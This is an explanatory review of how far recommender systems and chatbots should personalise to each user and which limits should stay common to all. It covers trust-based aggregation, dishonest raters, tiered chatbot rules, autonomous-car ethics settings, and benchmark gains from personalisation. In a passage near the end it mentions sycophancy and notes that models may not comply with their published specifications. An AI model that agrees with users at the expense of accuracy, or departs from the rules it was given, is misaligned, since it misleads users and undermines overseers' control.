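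| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 3 | 4 | 6 | ? | ? |
| First rater | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Second rater | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Average of the two raters | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 |

The average of the two raters' scores exactly matches the user's three ratings, so Danan and colleagues use it to predict the user's other two, 7 for d and 4.5 for e. They call such a blend a *virtual guide*. A standard collaborative filter gives the second rater no weight, because on the three items all of them have rated, the second rater's scores have a correlation of 0 with the user's, compared with 0.76 for the first rater's. The filter predicts 3.3 for d and 6.3 for e, so it recommends e over c, although both raters prefer c.

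Danan and colleagues prove that the only recommendations that meet both requirements are those based on virtual guides, in which no rater has a negative weight. The proof assumes people's preferences over gambles follow expected utility theory. Most of the result follows from the Pareto principle, which requires the system to use a weighted sum of other people's ratings. The acceptance principle then limits which weights are possible.

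The Pareto principle is reasonable if other people's approval counts in an item's favour, but some users have contrary tastes. If a user strongly prefers x to y and every other rater strongly prefers y to x, no recommendation can both follow the principle and match the user's preference. Danan and colleagues consider a weaker principle, which applies only when everyone else is indifferent between two items. It permits negative weights, so a system can learn from people whose tastes are the opposite of the user's.

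The acceptance principle is hard to dispute if ratings are accurate, but it requires the system to preserve every misclick. On Tournesol, contributors' comparisons contained about as much noise as real difference, so matching a user's past ratings exactly would often reproduce their mistakes.

With less data, many virtual guides fit equally well. If the user has rated only a and b, and each of the other two has left one item unrated, every virtual guide puts c above a and d above b, but the position of e varies between guides. The system can pick one guide and produce a complete ranking, or it can rank only the pairs that every guide orders the same way. Danan and colleagues prove that, under their two requirements, only the second approach guarantees that the user's later ratings will never reverse an earlier recommendation, as long as the ratings remain compatible with both requirements.

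Keeping all the guides also limits the influence of fake accounts. One fake account can add new guides, but exact copies of it add nothing, because the set of guides does not depend on how many people hold the same preferences. For the same reason, a thousand honest people with identical preferences count no more than one. Danan and colleagues assume that all ratings are honest, so this is a side effect of their method and not a full defence.

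### Finding reliable raters from a few judgments

Users may not know any of the raters. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows how someone can find good items by judging a few personally, even if most raters are dishonest. In the paper's model, a fraction α of the raters are reliable and the others may do anything, including coordinate. The person judging, called the manager, can check a small number of items and wants a list containing nearly all the good items and few bad ones.

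A majority vote fails if only 10% of raters are reliable. Looking for a group whose members agree with each other isn't enough either, because the other 90% could form nine groups of the same size, each with its own consistent set of false ratings. But there can't be many groups that large, so the manager can identify the honest one by judging a few items. If half the items on a false group's list are bad, the chance that ten random checks find only good ones is less than one in a thousand.

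The work required from the manager and each rater is guaranteed not to grow with the total number of raters or items. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the manager must rate 1/(βε²) items and each rater must rate 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the share of reliable raters, β is the share of good items, and ε is the share of errors the manager will tolerate. If half the items are good and the manager accepts 10% errors, the manager's figure is 200, whatever the share of reliable raters.

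The number of ratings required from each rater is much less practical. If 10% of raters are reliable, the formula gives 20 million ratings each, far more than anyone could supply. This is an upper bound for the worst case, and easier cases may need far fewer. Still, the result mainly shows that aggregation can work in principle when most raters are dishonest, and a website couldn't apply it directly.

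If every user acts as their own manager, the method personalises the choice of raters. For questions of fact, this works only if the user's own judgments are sound. Someone who believes a false claim about vaccines will pick out the raters who share that belief. For questions of taste, "reliable" would have to mean "similar to the user", and a group with unusual tastes may be too small for the guarantee to be useful.

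### Simulated juries

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that lets the person in charge of a system explicitly choose a panel of raters. Training a toxicity classifier on majority labels may discard the judgments of the groups that toxic comments usually target. With jury learning, a moderator can specify how many jurors are women or Black.

The system trains a model to predict how each rater in the dataset would label a new comment. It then draws a jury of raters who fit the moderator's specification, predicts each one's label and combines the predictions into a verdict, so the real raters don't have to read the comment. The moderator can see which jurors dissent and test whether a different jury would have reached another verdict.

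In a field evaluation, practitioners chose diverse juries, and their choices changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jury affects moderation, but not that the new decisions were better, because there was no agreed standard to judge them by.

A simulated jury depends on accurate predictions of its members' judgments. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing raters' demographic groups helps a model predict their individual judgments of toxic content. Adding group-specific components did not significantly improve the predictions, probably because people within a group disagree a lot. A juror's gender or ethnicity may therefore be a weak guide to their opinions. If so, someone who wants a particular viewpoint on the jury would do better to select raters by their past judgments of comments.

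Jury learning also differs from a personal trust list because a moderator usually picks one jury for a whole community. Everyone then gets the same score, based on an openly chosen set of raters. The same software could let each reader choose a jury, so that readers could apply different standards to the same comments.

### Feeds that users select

Bluesky, a social network, lets people outside the company publish feeds, and each user decides which to read. Users can also subscribe to independent services that label posts, and choose whether to hide posts with a given label or show them with a warning. Selecting a feed is much easier than listing trusted raters, because the user makes one decision and leaves the rest to whoever runs the feed.

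Fake accounts are still a problem under this delegation. A feed that shows only posts chosen by three named editors is safe from outsiders unless they fool an editor or hack an editor's account, but a feed that ranks posts by likes from all accounts is as easy to manipulate as any other unweighted count. Users would have to understand how a feed works to know how much it protects them.

A feed also bundles judgments on many subjects. DeFigueiredo and colleagues point out that trust depends on the subject, and give the example of someone who trusts their father with money but not to arrive on time for dinner. A reader might trust a doctor's feed on vaccines but not on politics. Separate feeds for separate subjects would address this, but would give the user more choices to make.

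### Bad choices, defaults and newcomers

These methods protect users from accounts they have not chosen to trust, directly or through others, but do little to protect them from untrustworthy people they have chosen. A user who trusts ten people who spread false health claims will get a ranking full of such claims, and the method may still satisfy every axiom in this section. This is hardly an objection for matters of taste, but for matters of fact, users are free to choose raters who are usually wrong.

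Chains of trust make careless choices more harmful. DeFigueiredo and colleagues mention a friend whose word one can trust but who is too naive to judge other people well. If 1% of people have unwittingly trusted an attacker, a user with 100 randomly chosen friends has a 63% chance that at least one of them has done so, which puts the attacker only two links away. Using only direct links avoids this danger but leaves far fewer ratings to work with.

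Letting people choose their raters also matters less if few of them do. If 95% of users keep the default list, the site's operator has in effect decided whose judgments count for them. The default list is also an attractive target, because if a million people start with the same ten recommended raters, an attacker who hacks one of those accounts reaches all million. The sensible default is probably a well-protected shared ranking, which committed users can supplement by choosing their own raters.

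A newcomer has no trust links in either direction. Altman and Tennenholtz's shortest-path rule treats every account a user cannot reach as infinitely far away, so for a newcomer all other accounts tie and the ranking is useless. Naming a few trusted people or organisations solves this quickly, and judging some items personally may also help.

Giving newcomers influence as raters is harder, because an honest new account looks exactly like a fake one. Solidago gives users with no trust a small voting right, but a purely personal trust network gives them none until someone links to them. An operator who treats newcomers more generously invites *whitewashing*, in which people with a bad reputation abandon their accounts and return under new names. Loiseau notes that an entry fee can prevent this, though honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

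## The case for personalising only within common limits

People who choose bad raters sometimes harm others as well as themselves. If parents fill their feeds with false claims about vaccines, their children may go unvaccinated and infect others. Under the fifth position, systems can adapt to each user in matters of taste, such as music or the length of an answer, but some other things stay the same for everyone. Its defenders have to explain which things should stay the same and who decides.

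### Benefits, risks and tiers

In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues made this case for chatbots when the leading ones did not yet adapt to individuals. They argued that these chatbots were already personalised haphazardly, because developers fitted them to the ratings of very few paid workers. In one dataset, about 20 people supplied 80% of the ratings, so everyone else got a chatbot that suited those 20 people and the developers who wrote their instructions.

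*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists the possible benefits and risks of deliberate personalisation. Many of the benefits have a matching risk.

| Affects | Possible benefit | Related risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Useful answers after fewer attempts | Unpaid work in giving feedback |
| The user | Answers that suit the user's needs and knowledge | Dependence on the system |
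| The user | Respect for the user's values | Reinforcement of the user's biases |
| The user | More control over the system | Profiling, with assumptions about the user's group |
| The user | A sense of companionship | Treating the system as a person and telling it secrets |
| Society | Better service for disabled people and speakers of neglected dialects | A wider gap between people with and without access |
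| Society | Less dominance by one culture's values | Polarisation |
| Society | More people shaping how systems behave | Malicious use, such as personalised fraud |
| Society | Higher productivity | Lost jobs |

Kirk and colleagues also list the loss of privacy and the environmental harm of running more complex systems as risks. The same feature often produces both a benefit and a risk. A chatbot that stores a user's medical history can give better advice, but the stored history can also leak. Kirk and colleagues do not rank the risks by likelihood or severity, and they draw many of them from research on social media and earlier AI systems. Their list therefore identifies possible harms without showing that they occur.

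To manage these risks, the 2023 paper proposes three tiers of rules:

1. The company that provides the model must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence.
2. That company, or another that builds a product on the model, may add rules of its own. These can be restrictions, such as a ban on hateful jokes, or requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis.
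3. Users decide everything else, including tone, style and reading level.

Nobody can override a rule from a higher tier, so a user could ask for a sarcastic chatbot but not for instructions on making a bomb. This gives the most power to the provider of a widely used model, whose rules apply to every product that other companies build on the model.

The tiers determine who sets each limit but give much less guidance on where it should be. One company might let users adopt far-right or far-left views while another permits only centrist ones, and both would comply. Kirk and colleagues suggest that chatbots might express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. Many people would accept that limit, but it needs a separate political argument to justify it.

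### Three ways to reflect disagreement

A common rule can also require variety. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which an AI system can reflect people's differences:

- Under *steerable* pluralism, the system answers from a specified viewpoint, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. Personalisation belongs here, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because it steers the system towards one user's values.
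- Under *Overton* pluralism, the system presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Under *distributional* pluralism, the system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose 60% of a country wants to ban cars from city centres and 40% does not. A steerable system gives a user who opposes the ban the arguments against it, while an Overton system gives every user the arguments on both sides. A distributional system supports the ban in 60% of conversations and opposes it in the rest. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd as advice, because chance decides which view each user hears.

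An operator could combine these approaches by steering on matters of taste, presenting the range of views on contested questions and giving everyone the same answer on settled ones. The operator would then have to decide which questions belong in each group. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The second criterion for reasonableness is a problem because millions of people can believe a claim that the evidence refutes.

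Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the danger of false balance and suggest reporting how much support each answer has. They also allow extra restrictions, for example on safety grounds. Steering raises a similar problem, since somebody has to decide which viewpoints a user may select. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to merge their answers, but the developers of either system still have to decide which perspectives are reasonable.

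### Choices that put other people at risk

The most familiar reason for a common limit is that one person's choice can harm another. Philosophers and lawyers have examined this in detail for self-driving cars, which may have to choose whom to endanger when a crash is unavoidable. A *personal ethics setting* lets each passenger decide in advance how the car should choose, while a *mandatory ethics setting* applies the same rule to every car.

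In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a dial that a self-driving car's passenger can set anywhere from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The passenger gives their own life a weight between 0 and 1, and other people's lives get the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the course with the lower result.

Suppose a passenger gives their own life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's 0.4, so their own counts one and a half times as much. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and driving on has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for driving on, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is only 70%, the weighted risk of driving on falls to 0.28, so the car drives on. A car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

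The argument for the dial is partly legal. Many legal systems excuse people who cause a death to save their own life. A programmer who decides years earlier that a car should kill several pedestrians to save its passenger is not in danger, and Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would excuse the decision. If the passenger sets the dial instead, the excuse might still apply.

Even so, their proposal has common limits. When the passenger is not at risk, the dial has no effect and the car minimises deaths. They also want the law to limit how selfish a setting can be. At a setting of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death, because it would give the pedestrian's death a weight of 0.05 and the passenger's risk a weight of 0.095. A manufacturer whose dial permitted an illegal choice would share the liability.

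In *Autonomous cars*, Gogoll and Müller argue that personal settings would leave everyone worse off, including the people who want them. In their example, one person rides alone in one car and two ride together in another, with each person equally likely to be in any of the three seats. Everyone in one of the cars will die. If both cars minimise deaths, the person riding alone dies, whereas if each car protects its own passengers and is equally likely to be the one that decides, the expected number of deaths is 1.5.

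The same assumptions give the risk to one traveller, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna:

| Johanna's chance of dying | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna is selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If Johanna alone is selfish, she is safe whenever she shares a car, because both cars then protect the pair. She rides alone one time in three. Her car decides in half of those cases and saves her, so she is at risk only in the other half, and her overall risk is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

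Whatever the others do, Johanna lowers her own risk by choosing the selfish setting. The others face the same choice, so everyone chooses the selfish setting and has a 1/2 chance of dying instead of 1/3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each person's best choice leads to a worse result for everyone. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to minimise harm. Johanna would have good reason to vote for that law, although she would break it if she could.

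The example leaves out people's freedom to refuse the car. In surveys that Contissa and colleagues describe, most people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers, and most seemed to oppose making the death-minimising kind compulsory. Suppose self-driving cars would cut a country's road deaths from 1,000 to 500 if everyone used them, and making the death-minimising setting mandatory would save another 10 lives. If the rule led a tenth of people to keep driving themselves, it would cause about 50 extra deaths, more than it prevented.

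People who agree that a rule should be common can also disagree about its content. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that personal settings let passengers sacrifice others for their own benefit, while a mandatory setting makes the state do the sacrificing and takes a grave moral decision away from individuals. He wants all cars built without any rule for choosing between lives.

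Unlike Johanna's preference, most preferences about rankings and chatbots, such as a taste for short answers, do not harm anyone else. The dilemma returns when chatbots act for people who compete. A job applicant gains an advantage if their chatbot exaggerates, but if every applicant's chatbot does so, the advantages cancel out and employers stop believing applications. A common rule against fabrication would then benefit applicants as well as employers. Limits in other cases, such as personalised fraud, can be justified without a dilemma because the victim gains nothing from the fraud.

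Harm to others is still an imprecise boundary. A feed that makes its reader slightly ruder affects other people too, but few would want a law against it. A usable limit has to specify how serious and how likely the harm must be.

### Wishes about how other people live

Some preferences concern other people even when no harm is involved. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, about what one has or does oneself, from *external preferences*, about what other people should have or do. He argued that a society that claims to count everyone equally should leave external preferences out of its calculations.

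Suppose that of 100 users, 10 want to watch videos by a gay couple, 60 have no preference and 30 want nobody to watch them. If every preference counts, the videos are rejected by 30 to 10. If only personal preferences count, meaning those about what users themselves watch, the 10 can watch the videos and nobody else has to. Counting the 30 objections would make what the 10 can watch depend on what other users think of them.

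Dworkin also applied this to friendly wishes. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer benefits from an extra vote, which he called double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that each person is still counted only once, and that ignoring the admirers means ignoring something they care about. Dworkin later relied more on a different argument, that we add up preferences because everyone matters equally, and a preference that some people should matter less contradicts this. This argument works better against hostile wishes than against friendly ones.

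The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar view within utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall. In his essay on morality and rational behaviour, included in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He reasoned that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot require helping that person to hurt another. In later work he excluded all external preferences.

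For rating systems, this argument both supports and limits personalisation. If ratings affect only the rater's own feed, an external preference, such as a wish to control what others watch, has no effect on other users. Under partial pooling, it partly affects them through the shared score. A user's personal preferences should therefore shape their own ranking, without their external preferences shaping anyone else's.

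A click does not show which kind of preference lies behind it, so operators have to rely on the question they ask. Tournesol asks which videos deserve wide recommendation, so every answer is about what others should see. Dworkin's argument would exclude these answers if Tournesol counted them as wishes to be satisfied, but not if it treated them as evidence of what would be good for the public. They can be such evidence only if judgments of this kind can be correct.

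### If moral judgments can be true

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, if two people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, one of them is mistaken, just as in a disagreement about whether a vaccine works. Condorcet's jury theorem can then apply. If people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a system that returns each user's own opinion is wrong 40% of the time, while the majority of a large group is almost always right. For a realist, fitting moral judgments to the user gives up this reliability.

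Moral relativists hold that a moral claim is true only relative to the standards of a person or a culture, so two people who disagree can both be right. On this view, averaging their judgments is like averaging clocks from different time zones, where adding more clocks makes the average more precise but doesn't help anyone tell the time. For a relativist, a system that adapts to each user's standards loses nothing, and a shared score combines answers to different questions.

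Neither view settles how far to personalise. A realist may think the public is badly biased on a particular question, as whole societies were about slavery. If each rater is more often wrong than right, pooling makes the answer less reliable. Bracanović similarly argues that voting on ethics settings does not make the majority's policy right, except perhaps for radical relativists. A realist can treat a majority as evidence but still has to ask how good that evidence is.

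Relativists also have reasons to pool judgments. If moral truth depends on a culture's standards, individuals can still misunderstand those standards, and pooling judgments within the culture may correct their mistakes. This supports one score per culture rather than one per person. If moral truth depends on each individual's standards, people can still apply their standards carelessly or get the facts wrong, and ratings from others with similar standards can reduce that noise.

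Relativism also does not require tolerance, since relativists whose standards condemn cruelty can support banning it even for people with other standards. Moral realists can accept that people should be free to live differently, because one moral truth may be that people have a right to run their own lives.

Every option carries some risk for an operator who doesn't know which view is correct. Personalising too much makes the system less reliable if there are moral truths to find, and pooling too much overrides people's standards if there are none. But many moral disagreements are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about prison sentences because one believes that longer sentences prevent crime. Whichever view of morality is correct, a system can give both people the same evidence about whether they do, and adapt only to the weight each person gives to punishment, mercy and safety.

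### Clicks, statements and second thoughts

Even in matters of taste, a system has to decide which of a user's preferences to fit. Someone may click on celebrity gossip late at night, say in a survey that they want more science and, after thinking about it, want gossip only at weekends. A system fitted to the clicks would supply more gossip, while one fitted to the survey might supply science that the user never watches.

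Clicks are plentiful and require no effort, but they reflect impulses as well as considered choices. Stated preferences are easier to check with people, though some will describe the person they would like to be. The third option is to fit the preferences people would endorse on reflection. Hoang and colleagues call these *volitions*, meaning what people would prefer to prefer. Harsanyi set a stricter standard, defining a person's true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully and calmly.

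Nobody can observe these preferences directly. Tournesol records how long contributors take to answer and how they move the slider. Hoang and colleagues hoped to use these data to identify the more thoughtful ratings, but they presented this as a research aim rather than a working method. Sun and colleagues interpret a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, but it may equally be unreflective, and response times alone can't separate the two.

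Kirk and colleagues do not claim that users would, on reflection, endorse the way a chatbot has been personalised for them, particularly if the system infers their preferences from behaviour. Asking users directly at least gives them a chance to think about their preferences.

Fitting reflective preferences can also become paternalistic. An operator who claims to know what users would want on reflection can overrule everything they say. One safeguard is to show users the estimate and let them reject it. A system could ask the gossip fan in the morning whether to stop recommending gossip after midnight. If the fan agreed, the limit would be their own choice and would not have to apply to anyone else.

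### Limits in current use

AI companies already divide control much as Kirk and colleagues proposed. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has sorted its rules by level of authority since 2025. Neither businesses that build on the models nor users can override the top level, which covers matters such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Businesses can change some of the remaining rules, and users can change others, including many about style. The Model Spec also says that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it. A user can choose a friendly or cynical tone, but that choice is not supposed to alter the facts. Keeping the facts fixed also guards against sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with its users at the expense of accuracy.

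Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. It contains a short list of absolute prohibitions and a larger set of defaults. Businesses can adjust many of the defaults, and users can adjust some, for example by asking for swearing or harsh feedback. Both documents state how the companies intend their models to behave, but the models may not comply, and fitting a model to individuals may itself weaken its safety training.

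The European Union's Digital Services Act limits personalisation in a different way. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on *profiling*. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests. The Act does not specify how that version must rank content, so a feed in date order can satisfy the rule even if its quality is poor. Platforms may also keep the profiled feed as the default.

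Such a choice is of little use if it is hard to keep. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to make that choice last. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps kept switching users back to the profiled feed.

### Who should set the limits

Critics of common limits object that whoever sets them imposes their own values on others. A chatbot company that decides which political views are acceptable influences millions of conversations, though its users did not elect it. Removing the limits would not solve this problem, because people harmed by a personalised fraud, or by a car programmed to protect its passengers at other people's expense, did not consent either. That is a reason for having limits, but it does not show that a company should set them.

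One reply is to let the public set the limits collectively. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules. Such a procedure relies on pooled judgments even to decide when they should override individual preferences.

This reply leads to a regress, because somebody has to choose the participants, the questions and the voting rule. Suppose 60 of 100 people want to set limits by simple majority, and the other 40 want to require two-thirds. Until they agree, the company sets the limits. If a simple majority can choose the procedure, the 60 win. If the choice needs two-thirds, neither side has enough votes and the company stays in charge. The outcome depends on the rule for the first vote, and voting on that rule would raise the same problem. An and Du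 (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list the governance of what AI systems aim for as one of the field's unsolved problems.

Votes on limits also reintroduce external preferences, since a vote to stop others from watching something is based on a preference about how other people live. Following Dworkin, an organiser could restrict the ballot to harms that one person's choices impose on another, but that would itself be a limit the voters had not chosen.

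Political constitutions face the same regress, and societies manage it by starting from a rule that most people tolerate and allowing later votes to amend it. The regress matters less for some limits. If 98% of people want chatbots to refuse to help with child abuse, that rule passes whether the threshold is a simple majority, two-thirds or 90%. If 55% want to ban satire of religious figures, the ban passes only under a simple majority. A common limit is easiest to defend when almost any fair procedure would produce it. Supporters of a more divisive limit need a separate argument, such as harm to people who have no say in the choice.

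## How much people disagree and how much personalisation gains

A rule that 98% of people support does not need to vary between users. Where there is less agreement, the gain from personalisation depends on how much people's preferences differ. Tests often show large gains for simulated users but mostly small ones for real people.

### The room for personalisation

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats the room for personalisation as the gap between how accurately a shared model already predicts a user's choices and the highest accuracy a personal model could reach. That maximum depends on how consistent the user is, because no model can reliably predict a choice that the user might make differently tomorrow. If the shared model is 65% accurate and the maximum is 80%, even a perfect personal model gains only 15 percentage points.

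Few studies measure how consistently people repeat their own judgments, which limits how accurately a personalised model can predict them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may not be reversals, because people could also rate the two answers about the same.

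If every changed choice is treated as a reversal, a repeat rate of 68% puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy between 68% and 80%, depending on how a person's inconsistency is spread across pairs. Suppose they have the same chance, *q*, of choosing their usual favourite in every pair. They repeat a choice with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 68% when *q* is 80%, so a model that knew all their favourites would be right 80% of the time. If they are instead certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they still repeat 68% of their choices, but the best possible model is right only 68% of the time. This range is rough, because the 68% comes from 75 judgments and has a margin of error of about 11 points.

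Dong and colleagues had no repeated ratings from people. They assumed, by analogy with survey questionnaires, that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9.

### When noise looks like disagreement

If nobody rates the same pair twice, noise and disagreement can produce identical data. Suppose half the users choose answer A over B 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time. Then suppose no user has a preference and everyone chooses at random. In both cases A gets half the votes, and two randomly chosen users agree half the time. Only repeated ratings by the same users can distinguish the cases, because users repeat their own choice 82% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

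In general, if you take the rate at which people agree with themselves when they repeat a comparison and subtract the rate at which they agree with one another, you get twice the variance between people in the probability of choosing A. Most datasets provide, at best, only the rate of agreement between people.

Dong and colleagues used a set of human ratings of paired summaries of Reddit posts, and kept the five people who had rated the most. At least one of the five dissented on 49% of pairs, and at least 30% of the raters dissented on 27%. Each person agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time.

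Five people with identical preferences could produce the same figures. Suppose all five rated every pair, chose at random on the 42% they found too close to call, and made a mistake 3.5% of the time on the rest. They would split on 49% of pairs and have at least two dissenters on 27%, and each would agree with the majority about 85% of the time. The real raters may well have had different preferences, but we can't tell from these figures.

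Ties can also inflate disagreement. When two people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, only one of them called a tie.

Prediction can help separate real differences between people from random slips. Slips can't be predicted, so if a personal model predicts new choices better than an equally well-trained shared model, some of the differences must be real.

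### Differences in values

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced a dataset of feedback on chatbot answers from 1,500 people in many countries. It includes representative samples of the UK and US populations, and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The study deliberately focused on controversial subjects, on which people disagree more than they do in everyday use.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead studied everyday requests, such as travel tips and help with writing. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values. For example, one reply to a bereaved person might appeal to their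 faith, while another might say that healing takes time.

The survey used two dimensions from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to personal autonomy. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share leaned towards each of the four combinations of these values, so even a separate score for each country would suit many people badly.

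Some of this spread must be chance. If the requests were divided evenly, each person's position on a dimension came from about seven choices, or fewer if they often picked the fourth answer. If people with no leaning chose at random among the other three answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some would look traditional or secular by chance.

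Offering people similar answers can also hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 language models, and almost all the English answers expressed secular values and personal autonomy. Only 41% of people scored in the same range on these two dimensions. When a model wrote four answers to a request, usually none expressed traditional values, so a person who wanted such an answer could not choose one. Standard training methods could not learn preferences on these dimensions even from PRISM, because its candidate answers were too similar.

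When the researchers asked one model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same choices.

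### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets, only one of which contains choices by people:

- P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. They disagree on 100% of pairs by design.
- PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models as users. At least one dissents on 87% of pairs, but at least 30% dissent on only 16%.
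- TL;DR is the set of Reddit summaries with five human raters, who split on 49% of pairs.

The table gives each method's accuracy with the most training data.

| Method | P-SOUPS (simulated) | PersonalLLM (simulated) | TL;DR (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, not retrained | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Shared model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Shared model told the user's ID | 50% | 72% | 61% |
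| One model per person | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Personalized RM, which learns a summary of each user and a shared score together | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Variational preference learning | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Group preference optimisation, trained to infer preferences from a few examples | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Retrieval of a user's three most relevant past choices | 48% | 51% | 49% |

The best personalised method beat the shared model by 37 points on P-SOUPS and by 4 points on TL;DR. On TL;DR, it was also 3 points better than a reward model that had not been retrained, while using a separate model for each person did slightly worse than the shared model.

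Personalized RM scored up to 6 points higher than a separate model for each person, which supports using other users' data. But with only 1,000 training comparisons on P-SOUPS, it scored 55%, while separate models scored 74%. Using other users' data can also work poorly for people with unusual preferences. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the shared model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy. Personalized RM reached 57%, and a separate model reached 71%.

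Dong and colleagues also tested new users on PersonalLLM. Group preference optimisation scored 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100 or 300. Separate models trained on a full dataset also scored 85%, while the shared model scored 74%. Copying the model of the most similar existing user gave 73–75%, and briefly retraining the shared model on the new user's comparisons gave 71–73%.

In simulations, some methods can recover differences between users when those differences are large and consistent. The designers chose the size of the differences, so the results do not measure how much real people differ. Simulated users also never contradict themselves, so the maximum possible accuracy in predicting their preferences is 100%.

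### Gains with real users

Cai and colleagues tested their Meta Reward Modeling method on more people, and Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL on real and simulated users. The PerSPL figures are for users who took part in training.

| Study | Whose choices | Shared model | The study's own personal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 1,287 people in PRISM | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| Cai and colleagues | 40 people rating Reddit summaries | 67.8% | 69.6% |
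| Xu and colleagues | 20 people rating Reddit summaries | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | 19 users of Chatbot Arena | 80.3% | 83.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 simulated users of PersonalLLM | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | 50 simulated users based on human ratings | 63.0% | 71.6% |

On PRISM, Cai and colleagues' method beat the shared model by 0.9 points, while none of the five other personalised methods they tried beat it. Part of that gain seems to come from a newer underlying reward model. When built on what appears to be the same version the shared model uses, their method scored 64.9%, a gain of 0.5 points. On Reddit, the same adjustment reduces the gain from 1.8 points to 1.0.

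The gains could be this small even if PRISM's participants had different preferences. After filtering, each participant had an average of six conversations, half of which the researchers kept for testing, and the candidate answers were so similar that there was little to disagree about. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users was about 38%, but with so few test conversations per person, accuracy would have been low for some users by chance alone.

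PerSPL's much larger gain of 7.5 points on Reddit summaries, in Xu and colleagues' tests, was measured against a weak shared model. That model scored 63.2%, less than the 64.5% of a reward model with no further training, and its results varied by almost 5 points between runs. Cai and colleagues got 67.8% from a shared model on the same dataset with much the same procedure. PerSPL's advantage over that figure would be about 3 points, so a badly trained baseline can add more to an apparent gain than personalisation does.

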